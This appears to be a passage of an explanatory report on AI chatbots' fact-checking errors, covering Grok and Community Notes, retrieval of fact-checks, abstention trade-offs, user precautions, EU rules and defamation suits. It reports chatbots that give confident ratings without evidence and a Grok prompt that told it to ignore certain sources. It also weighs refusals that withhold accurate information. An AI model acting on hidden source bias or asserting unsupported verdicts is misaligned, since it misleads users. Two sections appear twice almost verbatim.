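Anyone who checked the draft note against Grok, or the reverse, would have seen two sources agree. X's rating system had worked as designed by keeping the note off the post, but the draft still reached a senator and another AI system. The consequences went beyond a wrong answer, since a politician repeated the claim to the public and a news organisation had to defend accurate footage.

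For many other errors, the record covers only the chatbot's answer, not its effects. Grok's mistakes about the Glasgow fire in March 2026 are well documented, for example, but there is no comparable account of what anyone did because of them. The false claims that led to the Munich court ruling against Google had a clearer consequence, though the company is challenging the ruling. Consequences are easiest to trace when an answer is about a named person or company, because someone has a reason to complain. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, mentions that Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash.

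### Did Grok take the place of Community Notes?

Chatbots could also do harm by weakening other sources of correction. Volunteers may see little point in spending time on a note if anyone can ask Grok.

Two working papers found that activity in Community Notes fell after X began letting users tag Grok in March 2025. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before the launch to project what would have happened without it. In the three months after the launch, there were significantly fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than projected. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also found a "substantial reduction" in proposed notes. They suggested that chatbots may be replacing Community Notes more than adding to them, but said their paper gave no evidence of cause and effect.

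Three months is a short period for projecting a trend. It included the change of government in the US, when political posts may have attracted unusually many notes, and a later return to normal would look like an effect of Grok. The programme had also stopped growing before the launch. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the number of people writing at least one note a month levelled off at around 40,000 in the second half of 2024. Since the start of that year, the most prolific 1% of contributors had written 36% of all notes rated helpful, so the number of corrections readers saw depended heavily on a few people continuing to write them.

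Bobek and colleagues reached a different conclusion after analysing 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about between March and May 2025. They describe Grok as an early addition to Community Notes rather than a replacement. Only 4.9% of the posts they studied received any note. In 85.7% of cases where a note was shown publicly, a user had asked Grok about the post first. Posts with more requests to Grok were not significantly more or less likely to have a note requested or displayed.

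But their comparison can't rule out replacement. The study covered only posts that someone had asked Grok about, and it had no data from before the launch. If some volunteers stopped writing notes because of Grok, all posts would become less likely to receive one, so comparing posts with many requests to posts with few would not reveal the effect. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine whether Grok affects how often notes appear. Both findings could therefore be right. There is fairly good evidence that activity fell, but only weak evidence that Grok caused the fall.

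The number of Community Notes written by people may have fallen, but it does not seem to have collapsed. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, counted between about 54,000 and 70,000 human-written notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear decline. These figures start six months after Grok's launch, so they can't show whether the number dropped in the spring of 2025.

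AI may be changing Community Notes more by writing the notes themselves. AI programs wrote an average of 11% of displayed notes in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. Later in 2026, Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half of them. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) stresses that human raters remain an important check. However, X now supplies many of the drafts for a programme that was meant to be independent of the company.

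### What would be lost without the notes

If Grok replaced Community Notes, many false posts would lose a correction that most readers can see. Wack and Warren found about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. At the median of 44 views each, thirty replies would total 1,320 views, far fewer than a popular post receives, although a few Grok replies reach much larger audiences.

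Glauser reports that Grok and Perplexity mostly agreed with notes that called posts misleading, but judged 21% to 28% of those posts to be true. The notes are sometimes wrong, so these percentages are not error rates. But a reader who relied on a chatbot would often miss a warning that politically mixed raters had approved.

On the other hand, Community Notes does not flag most falsehoods. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a NewsGuard finding that the programme failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the November 2026 midterms. A chatbot could not have displaced a note on most of those claims, because none was displayed. Among the posts in Wack and Warren's study that did have a note, the first one typically came half an hour after the first request to Grok.

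### Publishers, Wikipedia and fact-checkers

Chatbots rely on other people's reporting. R Street found that AI-written Community Notes often cited Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press and fact-checkers such as Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact, while human volunteers more often linked to other pages on X. If chatbots and AI summaries take readers away from news and fact-checking organisations, those organisations could produce less of the reporting that chatbots use.

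The best evidence of lost readers is the randomised experiment in which Google's AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, it shows that the Overviews caused the drop. But fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less income or fewer articles, and many publishers have other visitors, such as subscribers and people who come straight to their sites.

The evidence that AI has reduced Wikipedia's traffic is a correlation. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, said that page views by humans had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. It blamed AI answers in search engines and the popularity of social video among young people, but the figure doesn't show how much either contributed. Wikipedia recruits its volunteers and donors from its readers, so a lasting decline could eventually affect its articles.

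The case that chatbots have damaged fact-checking organisations is weaker still. The number of these organisations has fallen slightly since 2024, but Meta's decision to end its partnership with outside fact-checkers is at least as likely a cause. Meta announced in January 2025, two months before users could tag Grok on X, that it would adopt a version of Community Notes instead.

Fact-checkers seem to see AI as a potential help as well as a threat. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them, who thought that AI note-writers and volunteer notes could support professional fact-checkers but not replace them. Independent evidence supports this view, although people also tend to think their own work is hard to replace. In both Full Fact's tests and DFRLab's study of the Tel Aviv airport video, chatbots often corrected themselves only after a human had published a correction.

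Because of that dependence, chatbots could plausibly get worse at checking new rumours if fact-checkers and reporters lost readers and money and published fewer checks as a result, leaving chatbots less to find. Nobody has yet shown this happening. Answers about old falsehoods could stay accurate, so an audit that used well-known claims might not detect the decline.

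## What reduces the risk?

AI companies, users, independent testers and governments can all help reduce wrong or skewed answers. Giving the chatbot better evidence is the remedy with the largest measured effect, but it helps least with new rumours.

### Giving chatbots the fact-checks

DeVerna and colleagues, who tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact had rated, also tried giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. They had GPT-3.5 summarise each article in a paragraph, added PolitiFact's verdict to the end, and stored 24,451 of these summaries in a database. For each claim, a program found the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning and gave them to the model. The researchers instructed the model to use the most relevant ones, or to answer "not enough information" if none was relevant.

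With this help, GPT-4o chose the same label as PolitiFact for 86% of claims, up from 27%. Its macro F1, which weights all six labels equally, rose from 0.26 to 0.90. Across all models and settings, scores rose by an average of 233%, a figure that is so high partly because they started so low. GPT-4o with web search gained less, going from 77% to 92%, because it could already find many of the articles itself. Many of its remaining mistakes were probably mild, such as calling a "Pants on Fire" claim "False".

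In this test, the right summary was among the top three 96% of the time and included the verdict, so the models mostly had to recognise it and copy the rating. The smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama, still never scored above 0.44, so good evidence doesn't make up for a weak model.

The method doesn't work for claims that nobody has checked. In the study of the 2022 US midterms, fact-checkers checked fewer than half of the rumours, typically four days after a rumour appeared. Until a fact-check exists, a search of the database can return only summaries of other claims. The model should then decline to rate the claim, but the models in this test often gave a rating when the matching summary was missing, and sometimes declined when it was there.

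A database of fact-checks would also do little for people who doubt accurate reports, because fact-checkers publish few confirmations. Volunteer notes that confirm true posts could supply some of the missing confirmations if X displayed them.

Running such a system would be much harder than testing it. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* points out that the database would need to cover many subjects, keep up with events and deal with conflicting evidence. Someone would also have to choose the fact-checkers, and that choice could introduce a skew. The search versions of GPT already cited mostly sources that Democrats share more than Republicans do, including PolitiFact. Nearly 99% of the sources had a good credibility rating from NewsGuard, and the measure of political lean is based on who shares a site's links, not on whether its articles are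 slanted. Still, Republicans who distrust PolitiFact are unlikely to trust a chatbot that repeats its verdicts.

In Full Fact's trial, chatbots had no special database and had to find new fact-checks on the web. In 33 cases, at least one model made a major error before the charity published its article, and in five of those, at least one model repeated its mistake afterwards. For example, Grok still treated an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated. ChatGPT made errors in nine cases before publication, and the charity listed none from it afterwards.

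The trial had no comparison group of claims without a published check, so some answers may have improved because other outlets had covered the story by then. But several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's article, so the article probably helped. Fact-checkers can therefore improve chatbots' answers by letting AI companies' programs read their pages, as many already do. They pay for the work, though, and may lose readers to the chatbot that uses it.

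### When should a chatbot decline to answer?

If a chatbot can't find good evidence, it can decline to give a verdict. This prevents some errors but also withholds some correct answers. The table shows three hypothetical chatbots given the same 100 questions.

| Chatbot's policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
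| Declines when unsure | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% |
| Answers only when almost certain | 25 | 1 | 74 | 96% |

The last chatbot looks best if we count only the answers it gives, but it leaves three-quarters of the questions unanswered. Which one serves people best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Call the harm of a wrong answer *k* times the benefit of a right one, and count an unanswered question as zero. Then

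net benefit = right answers − k × wrong answers

When *k* is above 0.5, the chatbot that declines when unsure is better than the one that answers everything. When *k* is above about 3.9, the most cautious chatbot is the best of the three. Someone settling a bet about a football match might prefer a less cautious chatbot, but someone asking whether two medicines are safe together should prefer the most cautious one.

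The same calculation applies to NewsGuard's audits. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots stopped declining to answer, they gave 14 more debunks and 17 more false answers per 100 prompts. That was an improvement only if the harm from a false answer is less than about 82% of the benefit from a debunk. I would not rely on the exact figure, because a third of the prompts were malicious requests rather than real questions.

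## What reduces the risk?

AI companies, users, independent testers and governments can all help reduce wrong or skewed answers. Giving the chatbot better evidence has the largest measured effect, but it helps least with new rumours.

### Giving chatbots the fact-checks

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact had rated, and also tried giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. They had GPT-3.5 summarise each article in a paragraph, added PolitiFact's verdict to the end, and stored 24,451 of these summaries in a database. For each claim, a program found the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning and gave them to the model. The researchers told the model to use the most relevant ones, or to answer "not enough information" if none was relevant.

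With this help, GPT-4o chose the same label as PolitiFact for 86% of claims, up from 27%. Its macro F1, a score that weights all six labels equally, rose from 0.26 to 0.90. Across all the models and settings, scores rose by an average of 233%, a figure that is high partly because they started so low. The version of GPT-4o with web search could already find many of the articles, so it gained less, from 77% to 92% of claims. Many of its remaining mistakes were probably mild, such as calling a "Pants on Fire" claim "False".

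In this test, the right summary was among the top three 96% of the time and included the verdict, so the models mostly had to recognise it and copy the rating. Not all of them could do this. The smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama, never scored above 0.44, so good evidence doesn't make up for a weak model.

The method can't cover a claim that nobody has checked. Fact-checkers covered fewer than half of the rumours in the study of the 2022 US midterms, typically four days after a rumour appeared. Until a claim is checked, a search of the database can return only summaries about other claims. The model should then decline to rate the claim, but the models in this test often gave a rating when the matching summary was missing, and sometimes declined when it was there.

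A database of fact-checks would also do little to help people who doubt accurate reports, because fact-checkers publish few confirmations that a report is true. Volunteer notes that confirm true posts could supply some of the missing confirmations if X displayed them.

Running such a system would be much harder than testing it. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* points out that the database would need to cover many subjects, keep up with events and deal with conflicting evidence. Somebody would also have to choose the fact-checkers, and that choice could introduce a skew. The search versions of GPT already cited mostly sources that Democrats share more than Republicans do, including PolitiFact. NewsGuard gave nearly 99% of the sources a good credibility rating, and the measure of political lean reflects who shares a site's links, not whether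 its articles are slanted. But Republicans who distrust PolitiFact are unlikely to trust a chatbot that repeats its verdicts.

In a trial by the charity Full Fact, chatbots had no special database and had to find its new fact-checks on the web. In 33 cases, at least one model made a major error before Full Fact published its article, and in five of those, at least one model repeated its mistake afterwards. For example, Grok still treated an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated. ChatGPT had made errors in nine cases before publication, and Full Fact listed none from it afterwards.

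The trial had no comparison group of claims without a published check, so some answers may have improved because other outlets had covered the story by then. But several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's article, so the article probably helped. Fact-checkers can therefore improve chatbots' answers by letting AI companies' programs read their pages, though the fact-checkers pay for the work.

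### When should a chatbot decline to answer?

A chatbot that can't find good evidence can decline to give a verdict. This prevents some errors but also withholds some correct answers. The table shows three invented chatbots given the same 100 questions.

| Chatbot's policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
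| Declines when unsure | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% |
| Answers only when almost certain | 25 | 1 | 74 | 96% |

The most cautious chatbot looks best if we count only the answers it gives, but it leaves three-quarters of the questions unanswered. Which policy serves people best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, and an unanswered question does neither. Then

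net benefit = right answers − k × wrong answers

If *k* is above 0.5, declining when unsure is better than answering everything, and if *k* is above about 3.9, the most cautious of the three policies is best. Someone settling a bet about a football match might prefer the chatbot that answers everything, but the most cautious one is the better choice for checking whether two medicines are safe together.

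In NewsGuard's audits, as chatbots stopped declining to answer between August 2024 and August 2025, they gave 14 more debunks and 17 more false answers per 100 prompts. By this formula, the change helped users only if the harm from a false answer is less than about 82% of the benefit from a debunk. The figure is rough because a third of the prompts were malicious requests rather than real questions.

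AI companies could train chatbots with a scoring rule that deducts points for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. This works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If only one company adopts the rule, it may lose users to a competitor whose chatbot always answers.

Counting an unanswered question as harmless understates the harm when people treat the lack of an answer as evidence. One critic of Governor Newsom took Grok's failure to find the source of Newsom's photographs as proof that they were fake, and in one experiment the label "Unverifiable" lowered people's trust in true headlines. A better reply would explain what the chatbot looked for and say that finding nothing doesn't make the claim false.

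A refusal can also mislead when good evidence exists. A chatbot that won't say whether people are warming the climate suggests that scientists haven't settled the question. Timoneda uses the term "transmission" for what a reply conveys without stating a position, including through the wording of a refusal.

### What users can do

Users can take some precautions in a minute or two, without waiting for a company or a regulator to act. Researchers have tested some of these more thoroughly than others.

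Fairly good evidence suggests that asking neutral questions reduces the risk of errors. In the experiment by Suzgun and colleagues, models made many more errors when a question contained a small factual mistake. Asking who damaged a monastery is therefore safer than asking why Ukraine bombed it. Neutral wording helps only with assumptions the user notices.

Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy expert, recommends asking the chatbot a second time. He told Huo that he asks it to look at the evidence and the sources and give him a summary, and that the second response is usually better. This is his own experience, and NPR's experiment did not test it. The advice is plausible, since a chatbot may search again or find a conflict between its sources. But Grok gave contradictory answers about the Tel Aviv airport video within a minute, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a better one. The request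 also shouldn't hint at the answer the user wants, because the chatbot may simply agree.

Experiments suggest that opening the cited page can help. When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read passages from Wikipedia judged the claim better than those who read ChatGPT's explanation. In Liao and Sundar's health experiment, people who clicked a verification button trusted false information less. Checking who published the page also helps. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story than in those where it succeeded. The cited page can also be false, so Full Fact recommends finding and comparing credible primary sources for important claims.

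Full Fact's list of errors gives a rough idea of how much it helps to compare two chatbots. Grok made a major error in 23 of the 33 cases, and ChatGPT made one in only five of those 23. Someone who doubted Grok's answer and asked ChatGPT would therefore usually have avoided a second major error, though they would not necessarily have got a clear and correct answer. Checking ChatGPT against Grok works less well, because Grok also made a major error in five of the nine cases where ChatGPT did. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted other AI tools did better, but they had chosen to do so and may have been more careful in general.

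All these techniques work only if people use them, and most people rarely open a link. They are most useful to someone about to act on an answer or share it.

### Tests that outsiders can repeat

Full Fact says no independent body systematically evaluates whether AI services give accurate, transparent and consistent information, so it is developing a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Testing the ordinary apps by hand would answer the companies' main objection to Full Fact's trial, but it takes much more work.

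Companies can also correct their answers to the questions in a test without improving anything else. Bing and Google, for example, both changed what they showed for some of NPR's questions after the test. A benchmark therefore needs new questions in every round. But if the old questions are never published, outsiders can't check the wording or the scoring. Alyukov and colleagues had this complaint about NewsGuard's work. Publishing the questions after each round would deal with both problems. The benchmark should also include true claims that people have doubted.

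Audits of political skew have to track changes over time because, as Timoneda points out, whoever controls a system's political behaviour can change it without notice. He adds that nobody outside the company currently checks that behaviour. He designed his test so that any developer could run it on its own systems. A company could do this before each release and publish the results, but it has little reason to publish bad ones.

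Companies also withdraw old versions, so nobody can repeat Timoneda's comparison of two Grok releases. DeVerna and colleagues warn that their results may change as companies update their models. Researchers can cheaply save each new version's answers to a fixed set of questions without needing permission. But asking an old version a question that wasn't in the set would require access to that version, which the company would have to provide.

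Published system prompts are easier to inspect and have already revealed one of the instructions that told Grok which sources to ignore. But Timoneda notes that a company can also influence answers through the rules for people who rate them during training, programs that block a question before the model sees it, and filters that change a reply before it reaches the user. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, but an outsider usually can't tell which step produced a particular answer. Finding no bad instruction in a published prompt is therefore only weak evidence that a chatbot is neutral.

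### New duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, which require it to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including those to elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' health.

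Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and share data with researchers. Approved researchers can request data to study risks to society, and others can collect publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the law to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

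The scope of these duties is less clear. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but ChatGPT often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a "related system", though the Commission has not yet decided this. The duties concern risks across the whole service, so they don't entitle a user to a correct answer.

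### Lawsuits over false answers

People and companies have gone to court over false answers about themselves. In the best-known ruling, a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), Google's AI Overviews had linked the publishers to scams, apparently by mixing them up with other companies, and none of the cited pages made that connection. The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement, not as a list of other people's pages.

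A court in Aachen applied similar reasoning to Google's AI Mode on 24 September 2026. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, a search for a doctor's name produced an answer that attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to him. The doctor complained the same day, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter. The court held that Google could easily have checked the answer by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have detected the mistake. The order came less than four weeks after the doctor learned of the answer. Pfitzer also mentions a comparable German decision against X over Grok.

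German courts don't always hold Google responsible for AI summaries. Beckmann (2026) reports a Berlin decision from June about summaries that compared branded perfumes with cheap imitations. The court found that Google hadn't used the trademarks itself because it didn't steer the content of the summaries. The decision concerned trademark law, not false statements about people, so it doesn't directly contradict the other two.

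American cases are at an earlier stage, and neither plaintiff described here has proved his claims. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He says that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. In Illinois, James Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence and continued to show false claims long after he told Google they were wrong. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September, and he filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

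In the US, a public figure must usually show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This standard is hard to apply to a program. Starbuck argues that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says that the chatbot's answers included this claim. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this argument as a way of proving malice. The judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to dismiss it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The theory looks weak because chatbots can't reliably report how their makers trained them. Telling the company about a false answer and recording its response, as Keene says he did, seems a more promising way to show what the company knew.

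A suit over medical advice would test a different kind of liability. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor's allegation that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. He would need to show that the advice caused the delay, and the doctors in the bromide case could not establish a causal link of that kind.

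Defamation law helps people and companies that can show a chatbot's answer damaged their reputation. It does little about a chatbot that places a video of a fire in the wrong country, because usually nobody has grounds to sue. It also gives chatbot makers a reason to fix false answers about people who complain, while errors about everyone else can persist.

### Could the cure introduce a new skew?

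Liability can discourage true answers along with false ones. No company can guarantee that its chatbot will never make a mistake, so a company that fears lawsuits may refuse to let it discuss real people or may withdraw the product. Techdirt notes that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, but that a chatbot company can't do the same because its whole service is generated answers.

The Munich court gave little weight to free speech because it reasoned that an AI's opinion comes from an algorithm, not from anyone's beliefs, and that offering AI search is mainly a business activity. This answers the objection that Google has a right to express itself, but readers also have an interest in getting information. They lose accurate information if a chatbot refuses to discuss a politician's real criminal conviction because its maker fears being sued. A duty to correct specific errors after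 a complaint, like the one Google failed to meet in Aachen, carries less of this risk than liability for every first mistake. The company would still need to check complaints, or people could use them to remove accurate but embarrassing answers.

Governments could also skew chatbots' answers. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be politically neutral. The order doesn't regulate what companies offer the public, but a company might prefer to train one model for all its customers.

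Few people would object to requiring truthfulness or neutrality, but someone has to decide whether a model meets the standard. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas" and gives no comparable example from the right. Officials may also have a stake in particular facts. Trump has falsely claimed that the 2020 election was rigged against him, so a chatbot that answers correctly contradicts the president whose administration judges its neutrality. A different government could misuse the same power to favor other views. In China, where the state has more control, this has gone further, and chatbots refuse to answer some questions.

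Rules about disclosure give officials less influence over a chatbot's answers than rules about what counts as neutral. The order lets companies show neutrality by disclosing material such as system prompts and evaluations, and the European law relies largely on risk assessments, audits and access for researchers. Officials can still pressure a company through its risk assessment, for instance by treating criticism of the government as a threat to public security. Independent researchers would be more likely to notice the effect if they could compare the chatbot's answers before and after such pressure.
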